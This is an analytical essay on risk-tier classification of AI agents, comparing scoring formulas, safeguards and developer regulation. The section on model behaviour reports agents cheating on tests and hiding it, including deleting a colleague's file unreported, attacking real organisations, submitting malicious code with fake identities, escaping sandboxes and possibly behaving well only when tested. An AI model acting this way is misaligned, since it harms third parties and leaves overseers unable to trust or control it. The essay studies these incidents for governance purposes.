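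A rule that depends on the highest score also lets one scoring error change the tier. *ARC* gives the example of an agent that handles purchases and payments. It scores the agent's action authority 1, the level for read-only or advisory agents, although its rubric gives 3 to agents that can execute transactions in full. That makes the agent medium risk. Correcting the score would move it to the top tier. *ARC* acknowledges that assessors may interpret the dimensions differently, but this example suggests that clearer rubrics won't be enough.

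### VITAL and its multipliers

The VITAL framework, by Burugupalli and colleagues, combines the dimensions by multiplication. The assessor starts with a base score from 1 to 10. An agent that retrieves information gets 1, one that recommends gets 5 or 6, one that carries out approved actions gets 7, and one that changes its own decision rules over time gets 10.

The assessor then multiplies the base score by factors for reversibility, transparency and patient impact. The first two range from 1 to 1.5, with higher values for actions that are hard to undo or outputs that are hard to explain. The patient impact factor is 1 if no impact is plausible, 1.25 if the impact is indirect, 1.5 if the agent affects who can join a trial, and 3 if it affects direct care or safety. A result below 5 is low risk, 5 to 10 is moderate, 10 to 20 is high, 20 to 35 is very high, and above 35 is critical.

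Burugupalli and colleagues applied this to four agents for clinical trials, two of them based on real AstraZeneca systems. They then repeated the calculation with the factors closer together, so that 1.25 became 1.1 and 1.5 became 1.25:

| Agent | Base score | Original factors | Factors closer together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses diseases and treatments | 8 | 10.0, high | 8.8, moderate |
| Ranks possible trial sites | 5.5 | 6.9, moderate | 6.1, moderate |
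| Suggests fixes for slow recruitment | 6 | 11.7, high | 8.0, moderate |
| Compares trial designs | 9 | 30.4, very high | 17.6, high |

Three of the four agents moved down a tier, and the disease analysis agent overtook the recruitment agent, although nothing about the agents had changed. Burugupalli and colleagues call the factors illustrative and want each organisation to calibrate its own. An agent rated "high risk" at one company may therefore be "moderate" at another, and a company can lower its tiers by choosing smaller factors. They plan to test whether independent assessors reach the same tier, which would reveal disagreement about the inputs but not whether the factors are right.

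The formula also gives the base score far more influence than reversibility, because the base score can raise the result tenfold and reversibility can raise it by at most half. An agent with no direct effect on patients can't reach the critical tier, because its highest possible score is 33.75.

VITAL has minimum tiers for patient care that override the formula. If Deployment A, which summarises patient records for a clinician, has a base score of 2, easily reversible errors and partly explainable output, the formula gives 2 × 1 × 1.25 × 3 = 7.5, or moderate risk. But an agent that affects direct care must be rated at least very high risk, so A moves up two tiers. Deployment C, which renews prescriptions without a doctor's review, is critical because it affects direct care and has a base score of at least 7.

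These minimums work like the highest-score rule in *ARC*, except that only the effect on patients can trigger them. This is better than letting any dimension trigger them, because it leaves agents like D in a low tier. It is still rather blunt, since the same minimum applies whether A summarises records in intensive care or in a clinic for mild acne.

### The autonomy score in "Recursive Governance"

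Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, offer banks a formula that adds part of one score to part of another. The assessor rates the agent's impact, *I*, from 1 to 10 and its autonomy, *A*, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). Each tool adds between 0.5 points, for reading internal data, and 5 points, for irreversible actions such as wire transfers. The tool score, *T*, stops at 20. The risk score is:

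*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

The maximum score is 38. Tier 1, the highest tier, starts at 28.5. Tier 2 starts at 15.2, and everything below that is Tier 3.

The cap on *T* prevents a large number of harmless tools from dominating the score. For example, a document-indexing agent with 60 read-only tools would score 32 and wrongly rank near the top tier if the assessor simply added the tool points to impact times autonomy. With the cap and the weights, it scores 9.2 and stays in Tier 3. However, 40 read-only tools reach the same cap as four tools for irreversible actions, so the impact score, rather than *T*, has to distinguish an agent with many ways to read from one with several ways to move money.

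Autonomy has a much larger effect. If a person approves every action, the highest possible score for any combination of impact and tools is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, which is in the lowest tier. If a person only reviews the logs once a day, the score can't exceed 26. An agent that makes irreversible trades under daily review can therefore never be in the top tier, even though the reviewer sees the trades only after they are made.

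Human approval can also lower the score twice, by reducing both impact and autonomy. Narayanan and Nagaraj give an impact of 5 to an agent whose recommendations go to a human decision-maker, and 10 to one that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation. Suppose B has one tool, for wire transfers. If the clerk has to approve the transfer, B's impact is about 5 and its autonomy is 1, so it scores 5 and falls in the bottom tier. If B can make the transfer without approval, its impact is 10 and its autonomy is 5, so it scores 32 and falls in the top tier.

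The tier determines how thoroughly the bank tests the agent. In Tier 1, the bank tests whether hidden instructions in a document can hijack the agent and whether the agent stays within the limits of its tools. In Tier 3, the bank checks only the distribution of outputs. If the clerk approves transfers by reflex, B would skip the tests most likely to reveal that a forged invoice can change the account number.

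### Four deployments and four formulas

In the example below, the four deployments each have a score from 1 to 3 on every dimension. The scores are illustrative, and another assessor could defend different ones.

| Deployment | Autonomy | Action authority | Irreversibility | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Summarises patient records | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B. Drafts transfers for one-click release | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
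| C. Renews prescriptions without review | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| D. Answers policy questions | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A scores 1 on autonomy because a clinician decides what to do with each summary. B scores 3 on action authority because the transfers go out once the clerk clicks. C's errors are partly reversible, since somebody can cancel a renewal but a patient can't untake a tablet. The usual formulas then give these results:

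| Deployment | Mean | Maximum | Product of all four | Autonomy × stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2.25 | 3 | 18 | 2 |
| C | 2.5 | 3 | 36 | 9 |
| D | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The maximum puts all four deployments in the top tier, so it doesn't help in deciding which to examine first. The mean and the full product both rank C first and B second, with A and D tied. The product spreads them out much more, making C look twelve times as risky as A, but nothing in the scores supports that ratio.

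If only autonomy and stakes count, B drops from second place to last, behind an agent that looks up policies, because the two missing dimensions are the ones on which B scores highest. This is a serious problem for any scheme based on how closely people supervise an agent and how bad the outcome could be, but not on what the agent can do.

A and D get the same result from every formula because each has one 3 and three 1s, and none of the formulas depends on which dimension has the 3. But a wrong summary of a stroke patient's record is much worse than a wrong answer about parking permits. Giving stakes more weight would separate them, though somebody would have to justify the weight.

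A two-dimensional scheme can do better if its dimensions are well chosen. On the FDA's first axis, A and D are at step 1, B is at step 3 and C is at step 4. Multiplying by stakes gives 3 for A, 6 for B, 12 for C and 1 for D. B is second again, and A is now ahead of D. Even if the assessor puts B at step 2 because it only drafts, B stays second. The grid still leaves out how hard it is to recover a transfer, so B would score the same if the bank could cancel every payment for a week.

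### Doing arithmetic with ranks

The scores from 1 to 3 are ordinal, so a 3 on stakes is worse than a 2, but the scale doesn't show by how much. Adding or multiplying the scores treats those gaps as known.

Suppose the assessor believes that each level of stakes is ten times as bad as the one below and labels them 1, 10 and 100 instead of 1, 2 and 3. The levels stay in the same order, but the full product is now 100 for A and 90 for B, so A overtakes B. Neither set of labels is wrong, because the definitions of the levels don't specify a ratio.

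Without any assumption about gaps or weights, one deployment is clearly riskier than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. This settles two of the six possible pairs in the example, since C is riskier than both A and D. The order of the other four pairs depends on judgements built into the formula. With the FDA's first axis and stakes, every pair except A and B is settled, but the assessor has already made the judgements in deciding that an unsupervised answer is a milder activity than a supervised transfer.

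Grids that rate likelihood and severity have a related problem. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such grids can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Suppose a grid counts a yearly chance of error above 50% as high, and a loss above $50,000 as high:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error in a year | 60% (high) | 40% (low) |
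| Loss from the error | $15,000 (low) | $35,000 (low) |
| Rating on the grid | Medium | Low |
| Average yearly loss | $9,000 | $14,000 |

The agent with the lower rating costs more. Cox found that a grid can do worse than picking at random when likelihood and severity tend to move in opposite directions. A and D fit this pattern, which may well be common with agents because sensible organisations supervise them more closely when more is at stake.

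Cox's criticism is strongest when someone has the numbers and converts them into coarse levels anyway. An organisation about to deploy an agent often doesn't have those numbers. The company in the previous section needed 300 days of transfers to show that its agent's error rate was below 0.1%. Until then, a rough rating is probably the best it can do. It should use the rating to separate obviously different cases, such as C and D, and avoid arguing from small differences in a score.

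An organisation can also avoid the arithmetic by writing out the combinations. Four dimensions with three levels each have 81 combinations, too many to judge one by one. But the assessor could combine autonomy and action authority into one rating for what the agent does, and irreversibility and stakes into another for the harm that would remain after correction. Each rating needs a nine-cell table, and a third nine-cell table converts the two ratings into a tier, making 27 judgements in total. People can read and dispute these more easily than a multiplier of 1.25. The tables could still be wrong, but an error in one cell would be easier to find and fix.

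### Fixed tiers or separate ratings

Some agents will fall close to the boundary between tiers. Under VITAL, the disease analysis agent scores 10, the lowest score that counts as high risk. With a slightly smaller factor for patient impact, it would be moderate risk and need less evidence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce prefers requirements that rise gradually with risk, which would remove much of the reason to dispute a boundary.

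Some requirements can change gradually with risk, such as the number of test cases, the share of outputs that a person reviews or the limit on a single payment. Others are all-or-nothing, such as hiring an outside auditor, and a company's staff need to know whether they apply. A continuous score also looks more precise than it is. If two assessors can disagree by a whole level on action authority, the difference between scores of 9.9 and 10.1 is meaningless.

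Another possibility is to keep the ratings separate and attach different duties to each:

- High autonomy could require live monitoring and a way to stop the agent.
- High action authority could require tests of its permissions.
- High irreversibility could require a check before each action.
- High stakes could require outside validation.

D would then need monitoring but no outside validation, and B would need a real check before each payment even though a clerk is already involved. This matches the duties to the danger better than a single tier does. But separate duties can miss dangers that come from a combination of factors. For example, the lack of review in C matters so much because the agent handles medicines. A board or regulator responsible for hundreds of agents also needs a way to decide which to look at first.

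An organisation can use both a tier and separate ratings. It can use the tier to set priorities and decide who has to approve a deployment, and the ratings to choose safeguards. *ARC* partly does this, since its additional risk factors, such as handling personal data, affect which controls it recommends but not the tier. Engin and Hand's proposal to monitor dimensions against thresholds would also need the separate ratings, because a tier alone can't show which dimension has changed.

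Narayanan and Nagaraj separate an agent's tier from whether it is currently fit to run. In their simulation of 17 agents, the one that executes trades fails its tests, and the system blocks the six agents that depend on it directly or indirectly. One of the six is a lowest-tier agent that formats reports. It can no longer rely on its inputs, but raising its tier would make little sense because its own design has not become more dangerous. The separation also means that an agent isn't blocked merely for being in the top tier.

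### Whether safeguards should count

IMDRF's 2025 document advises manufacturers to categorise risk before accounting for safeguards. Burugupalli and colleagues likewise base the initial rating on "effective autonomy", which covers everything the agent could plausibly reach if a control failed or an attacker got in.

Assessors set the tier before considering safeguards because the tier determines how thoroughly the safeguards are tested. If an assessor sets the tier by assuming that the safeguards work, the testing may be too limited to show that they don't. Safeguards can also weaken after deployment, for example when a clerk stops reading the actions they are meant to review, or an administrator switches off a spending limit during a busy week. If the tier depended on those safeguards, the agent would then be in the wrong tier, perhaps without anyone noticing.

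The scored example does not follow this advice, because B gets a 1 on autonomy only because of the clerk's click. Without the click, B scores 3, 3, 3 and 2. Its mean rises from 2.25 to 2.75 and its product from 18 to 54, which puts it ahead of C on both. The order at the top depends on whether this safeguard is counted, but is the same under the mean and the product.

A's low autonomy score is easier to defend because the summary can't affect treatment unless a clinician reads it. In B, the bank could remove the click and the money would still go out. An assessor can test for this difference by asking whether removing the person would make the harm impossible or only leave it unchecked.

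The objection to rating inherent risk is that it gives companies no reward for safeguards. Suppose one bank holds its agent's transfers for 24 hours and checks new account numbers by phone, while another lets its agent send transfers at once. If both agents are in the same tier with the same duties, the first bank gains nothing in the classification by paying for safeguards, and it may decide to spend the money elsewhere. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wants requirements to take account of safeguards, though its stated concern is that requirements should be in proportion to the risk.

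The objection is valid for schemes that stop at the inherent rating, but answering it doesn't require counting safeguards in that rating. The inherent tier can determine how much evidence the bank has to produce, and the residual rating can determine what the agent may do. A bank that shows that its checks work could get a higher payment limit or less frequent reviews. The agent would keep its inherent tier, so the bank would still have to test the checks regularly.

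A company can also lower the inherent rating by removing some of the agent's abilities instead of supervising their use. If the bank takes away the agent's payment credentials and a clerk must enter each transfer in a separate system, the agent has less action authority. A payment limit that the agent cannot change also reduces its authority. These limits are safeguards, but they hold even when nobody is monitoring the agent, provided that the company enforces them outside the agent.

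Limits and safeguards are not always easy to tell apart, because an administrator can restore credentials or raise a limit. Burugupalli and colleagues' reference to foreseeable failure helps distinguish them. A cap that any employee can lift should not lower the inherent rating, but a cap that can be lifted only with the recorded approval of two senior managers probably should.

For the residual rating, the bank has to estimate how much each safeguard reduces the harm. Scoring B's autonomy as 1 instead of 3 cuts its product by two thirds. If the product stood for expected harm, the bank would be assuming that the clerk prevents two thirds of it. That is slightly more than the catch rate of about 60% in Yan's experiment and far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, so the bank should measure how much its own clerks catch.

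## Whether the model can be left out of the classification

An organisation could ignore the model when it assigns tiers if any other model, with the same tools and permissions, would be about as dangerous. Four claims count against that assumption:

1. Models behave differently in identical settings.
2. An agent may go beyond the authority that somebody gave it.
3. Some capabilities are dangerous in anyone's hands, and a model has no fixed deployment once its developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run it.
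4. One flaw in a model reaches every deployment built on it.

Differences in conduct and breaches of authority involve an agent that an organisation runs, so assigning that agent a better tier might address them. Published weights and shared flaws are harder to address because no single deployer can see or prevent the harm.

### Different models in the same setting

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests on AI models. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat, with results for 20 models, each tested in 25 scenarios. Cheating includes passing a check without doing the work, and crossing a boundary to finish a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another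 team was still using and finished without reporting it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The formula in *Recursive Governance* uses only impact, autonomy and tools, so a bank's agent would get the same score with either model.

That gap is far too wide to be chance, but narrower gaps may be. Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, according to Faisal. If that means 125 runs per model, 0.8% amounts to a single run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

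A developer's name doesn't reliably predict how its models behave. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, more than three times the rate of Opus 5.5. A buyer therefore needs results for the exact version, and from more than one test. Google's newest models, for example, were among the strongest at resisting instructions that attackers hide in the material an agent reads, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheated less.

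The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its capability evaluations. The rates it measured were closer together than Gray Swan's, at 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus over 475 runs each, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI tested different models on different tasks, so its results don't contradict Gray Swan's. According to the news site CyberScoop, AISI found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and AISI's researchers suspect the training methods. If that is right, a tier based on capability would not reflect how a model behaves either.

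The setting also changes how a model behaves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate cheat, and when the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Instructions also change behaviour. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), strict warnings cut the cheating rate across 22 models from 33.0% to 8.5%, although eight models still cheated.

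A model's test score is therefore a starting point, and the organisation has to test the agent where it will work. A deployment-based tier can accommodate this first claim. The deployment description that Hsu and colleagues propose for banks already includes the model and its version, and good conduct can count like any other safeguard. A well-behaved model, like a clerk who reads each payment before releasing it, makes harm less likely but doesn't limit how bad it could be. The organisation should set the inherent tier on the assumption that the model may misbehave, and can then count tested good conduct in the residual rating.

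The choice of model then matters most where an agent could do the most damage. In deployment D, which answers policy questions, a model that cheats might invent an answer instead of looking it up. In deployment C, which renews prescriptions without a doctor's review, the same model might record a safety check it never made.

### Agents that exceed their authority

In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had to solve it inside a simulated network. In ten runs, an agent instead took action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

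Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, a count that also appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44 combined. The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off filters that normally block attacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but the agent also misbehaved in some runs without this fault. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such conduct is elsewhere.

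In October, AISI (2026) examined how far the model's failures to act as intended and respect its limits (alignment failures) had contributed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other providers' models produced similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

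Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement may come from better training, or the models may have recognised that they were being tested, in which case their good scores are weak evidence of how they will behave in deployment. In September, AISI had reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than two of its predecessors. A later version had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. The organisations used different versions and tasks, but their results make it hard to give the whole model line one grade for conduct.

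Cases like these have occurred at more than one laboratory. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overreached and tried to hide something. The catalogue gives no rate because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident.

Tiers can account for much of this, because action authority includes whatever an agent can technically do. AISI's agents had a narrow task but an open internet connection, and they did not break out of the test environment. An assessor who looked at the connection would have rated their action authority high. AISI similarly concludes that good containment should not depend on the model complying with its boundaries.

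An agent's network connection needs testing because its declared permissions may be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. The evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, so a risk tier based on the declared permissions would have been wrong from the start.

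Even a correct list of permissions is not enough to determine how dangerous an agent is. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. The access stayed the same, but a more capable model could do more with it. This is the best evidence against ignoring the model altogether when assigning a tier.

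The problem is greatest with open-ended tools such as a web browser or a command line. If a payment tool has a secure limit of $100, even a highly skilled agent can't send more than that. But how secure the limit is depends on the skill of the agent trying to get past it. Faisal reports that in July OpenAI's agents escaped an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An assessor who rates action authority therefore has to consider the model's skill, particularly when the agent has open-ended tools or could attack its own restrictions. With that addition, a deployment-based tier can account for most of the second claim.

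### Capabilities without a deployment

Suppose a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. A person who wants to do that will not report it for classification, and there may be no hospital, bank or other deployer for a regulator to inspect. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can refuse requests, look for misuse and cut off users. Once it publishes the weights, it loses these controls over every copy that people download.

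Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that safety tests of a published model reveal little about its modified versions. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 2023 model, using less than $200 of computing. Developers have since tried to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI found that this was effective in biological models with published weights, but that the effect may not last if someone trains the model further.

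Harm still comes from somebody's actions in a particular setting. But a regulator needs someone to put a duty on, and the developer may be the only organisation it can reach before the harm occurs. Deployment-based tiers can't address this problem, because raising the tiers of lawful deployments doesn't restrain someone who ignores them.

This does not justify a heavy class for every model with published weights. Toh and Jain accept that such models help with private use, independent audits and research, and note that a 2024 US government report found too little evidence to restrict them. A bank that downloads such a model can also classify its deployment like any other. The case for a duty on the developer is strongest for the few models that could help someone cause a catastrophe.

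### Flaws that no deployer can see

Suppose 5,000 organisations run agents on the same model, each handling 200 tasks a month, and a flaw causes a serious error in one task out of 50,000. Together they suffer about 20 errors a month, but a single organisation sees one roughly every 21 years and may well blame something else. Every organisation could correctly put its own agent in a low tier without anyone finding the flaw.

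The model's developer is better placed to find a fault in the model, but only if deployers report their errors. Deployers depend on the developer to tell them when the model changes. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA has asked how device manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to another company's model that could affect their products. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the agency lists limited visibility into such models among the risks.

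A deployment-based tier can therefore address only the deployer's part of the fourth claim. Even a low tier can require an organisation to record which model version it uses, report serious errors and have a way to switch the agent off. The developer has to be responsible for finding and repairing the flaw, whatever tiers its customers are in.

### Laws for developers

Three laws already put duties on developers of very large models, whatever their customers do with them:

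| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations; some duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days; larger developers publish a safety framework | Since January 2026 |
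| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

An operation here is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York has opened registration for developers and that fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

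In the EU, "systemic risk" means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, which can spread through the products built on them. A model above the threshold is only presumed to pose this risk. Its developer can argue that it does not, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

The revenue condition in the two state laws spares small companies the paperwork, but it fits the third claim badly. A small developer can publish the weights of a dangerous model as easily as a large developer can, yet neither New York nor California would require the small developer to publish a safety framework.

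### Training compute as a threshold

Lawmakers use training compute, the number of operations it takes to train a model, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A developer also can't lower it by changing "drives" to "informs" in the product's description. But regulators are concerned about what the model can do, which training compute doesn't measure directly.

Toh and Jain call compute a coarse measure whose link with capability changes as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later, and about 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. The model trained after two years would be below even the EU's threshold, despite being as capable as the first.

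In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Models below that threshold would not count as frontier models under the California and New York definitions. Those states' laws would still cover Anthropic as a company if any of its models crossed the threshold, but duties that apply to each frontier model would not apply to the models below it.

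Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. Outsiders therefore can't reliably check whether a model exceeds a compute threshold, and have to trust the developer's figure.

Compute can still help regulators decide which companies to watch. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company that can afford 10²⁶ operations can probably also build a dangerous model with fewer. A threshold is therefore more useful for selecting developers than for ranking their models. Toh and Jain would use compute only to set a minimum tier for models above a threshold. A model below it could still be placed in that tier because of what it can do.

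### Testing the product and keeping a file on the model

The FDA's discussion paper, which grades medical software by its independence and the consequences of its errors, also suggests a way to divide the work between manufacturers and model developers. The agency would evaluate the finished device, as the manufacturer has configured it, rather than the model alone. According to the law firm WSGR, tests of the model alone are unlikely to show that a device is competent, because its performance also depends on its prompts, the documents it retrieves, its guardrails and the user interface.

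A manufacturer that uses another company's model may not know how the developer trained or tested it. The FDA therefore asks about voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master Files". The developer would send confidential information to the agency, and manufacturers could refer to the file in their applications without reading it. Suppliers of materials and components already use master files to protect trade secrets. FDA reviewers could rely on the same information for every device built on the model.

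This design handles differences between models well, because the FDA would test each device with its model inside and the file would help reviewers interpret the results. It could also help with shared flaws, because if an error in one device came from the model, the agency would know which other applications referred to the same file. The FDA is also considering new tests after a change to the underlying model.

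The weak point is that filing would be voluntary. A developer that earns little from medical devices has little reason to disclose how it built its model, particularly if it tells customers not to use the model for clinical work. A manufacturer that depends on such a developer would have to find other evidence or choose a different model. The files would also not stop someone from misusing published weights, because that person never applies to the FDA.

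### MAIAM's four axes

Toh and Jain's proposal, MAIAM, combines the model and its use in each tier. It sets out who may access an AI system and on what terms. Tier 1 is for learning and allows broad, even anonymous, access. Tier 2 is for research and development, and requires registration and monitoring that increase with capability. Tier 3 is for frontier systems, which only vetted organisations could use. Their use would be recorded, and the weights would not be public.

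An assessor rates the system on four axes:

- **Capability:** training compute, general benchmarks and tests for dangerous abilities, with the most weight on the last of these at the boundary between Tiers 2 and 3.
- **Autonomy:** a scale from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, create other agents or change its own deployment.
- **Domain:** how severe the consequences could be where the system works, for example in aviation or critical infrastructure.
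- **Usage and safety:** what the developer offers the system for, and how well its safeguards have held up.

The highest rating on any axis determines the tier:

*T* = max(*T*_capability, *T*_autonomy, *T*_domain, *T*_usage)

A developer can't lower a model's tier by declaring a modest purpose. A frontier model offered as a teaching aid, for example, stays in Tier 3. The medical device rules leave a loophole here, because the declared purpose can decide whether software counts as a device.

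As in *ARC*, this rule can put too many deployments in the top tier. If deployments A to D use the same frontier model, the capability axis puts them all in Tier 3, including the agent that answers policy questions. With a weaker model, C would still reach Tier 3 because it acts for long periods on delegated authority. A might not, because Toh and Jain don't name medicine as a high-consequence domain, even though a wrong summary of a patient's record can be fatal.

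This is a fairly small problem when the tier is used to control access to the model. The organisation behind D might have to prove its identity once and let the provider keep records, or it could choose a smaller model, which is probably good enough for questions about parking permits. The same tier would be nearly useless as a guide to testing and supervision, because it would not separate D from an agent that renews prescriptions.

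It would be better to give the model and the deployment separate ratings. The model's rating can determine who gets access to it, whether the developer may publish the weights and what the developer must report. The deployment's tier can determine how the organisation tests and supervises its agent, taking account of what this model could do with the tools it has.

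## Declaring, checking and revising an agent's class

The bank or hospital that runs an agent knows which systems the agent can reach, but it also pays for the tests that a high tier requires. Every organisation that could assign the tier either lacks some of the facts or has a reason to prefer a low one:

| Who assigns the tier | What it knows best | What it often can't see | What it gains from a low tier |
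|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's abilities and flaws | Customers' tools, permissions and users | More customers, because their agents cost less to approve |
| Builder of the agent | The design and the built-in limits | How each customer has configured its copy | Faster sales and less testing |
| Deployer | The credentials, the users and the cost of an error | The model's training, and faults that only show up across many customers | Less testing and less staff time for review |
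| Outside body | How similar agents have failed elsewhere | Daily practice, such as how carefully clerks read | Nothing directly, but a paid assessor may lose clients if it is strict |

The deployer should declare the tier, because the tier depends mostly on things the deployer controls. The department that wants the agent is probably the worst judge of its tier, so a separate risk team should sign the declaration. The builder can help by stating which uses it has tested the agent for, and the widest permissions it has tested it with. A deployer that wants to go beyond these would need a new assessment.

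An outside body can't check every agent, but if it checks only those declared top-tier, it will miss most false declarations, because companies that cheat declare a low tier. The EU's medical device rules have this gap, since usually nobody outside the company reviews class I software before sale. Random checks of low-tier agents would help if the penalty is large enough. If a false declaration saves a company $60,000 and a regulator checks one low-tier agent in 20, the penalty must exceed $1.2 million to make lying unprofitable on average, even if every check uncovers the truth.

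### Responsibility for the agent

Four UK regulators take the view that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the responsibility of the organisation behind it. They regulate competition, finance, data protection and communications, and together form the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. Three weeks earlier, an official at the data protection regulator had said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

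The Competition and Markets Authority's guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, compares an agent to an employee. A business is responsible for what its agent does even if another company designed or supplied it, and breaking consumer law can cost the business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A deployer therefore can't defend a low risk tier by saying that its supplier chose that tier.

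Suppliers still have duties. According to the news site Claw Times, an earlier DRCF paper makes model providers responsible for logging and emergency shutdowns, system providers for controls suited to the setting, and deployers for oversight and reporting. A deployer needs information from both suppliers to choose a tier, so it should ask for it before signing a contract.

Regulators also depend on companies to volunteer information. The four regulators wrote to ministers in November about personal agents, and *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (Lewis Silkin, 2026) points out that one shopping agent can concern all four regulators at once. A company may therefore tell one of them much more than the others.

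### The EU's list and its exemption

The EU AI Act already lets companies classify many of their own systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, public benefits, credit and law enforcement. According to the European Commission, a system with one of these uses is high-risk unless an exemption applies. AI in regulated products such as medical devices can also be high-risk under separate rules.

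The list classifies systems by their purpose rather than by what they can do. It includes a read-only agent that ranks job applicants but not Deployment B, which drafts bank transfers, because the financial uses it covers are assessing people for credit and insurance. That is reasonable for a law that protects health, safety and fundamental rights, but a bank that used the list as its only guide would test the hiring agent thoroughly and barely test the payment agent.

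Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- It looks for patterns in earlier decisions, and doesn't replace or influence a person's assessment without proper human review.
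- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating the files.

The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, that is, use personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, health or reliability. An agent that ranks applicants therefore stays high-risk, while one that only converts their CVs to a common file format may be exempt.

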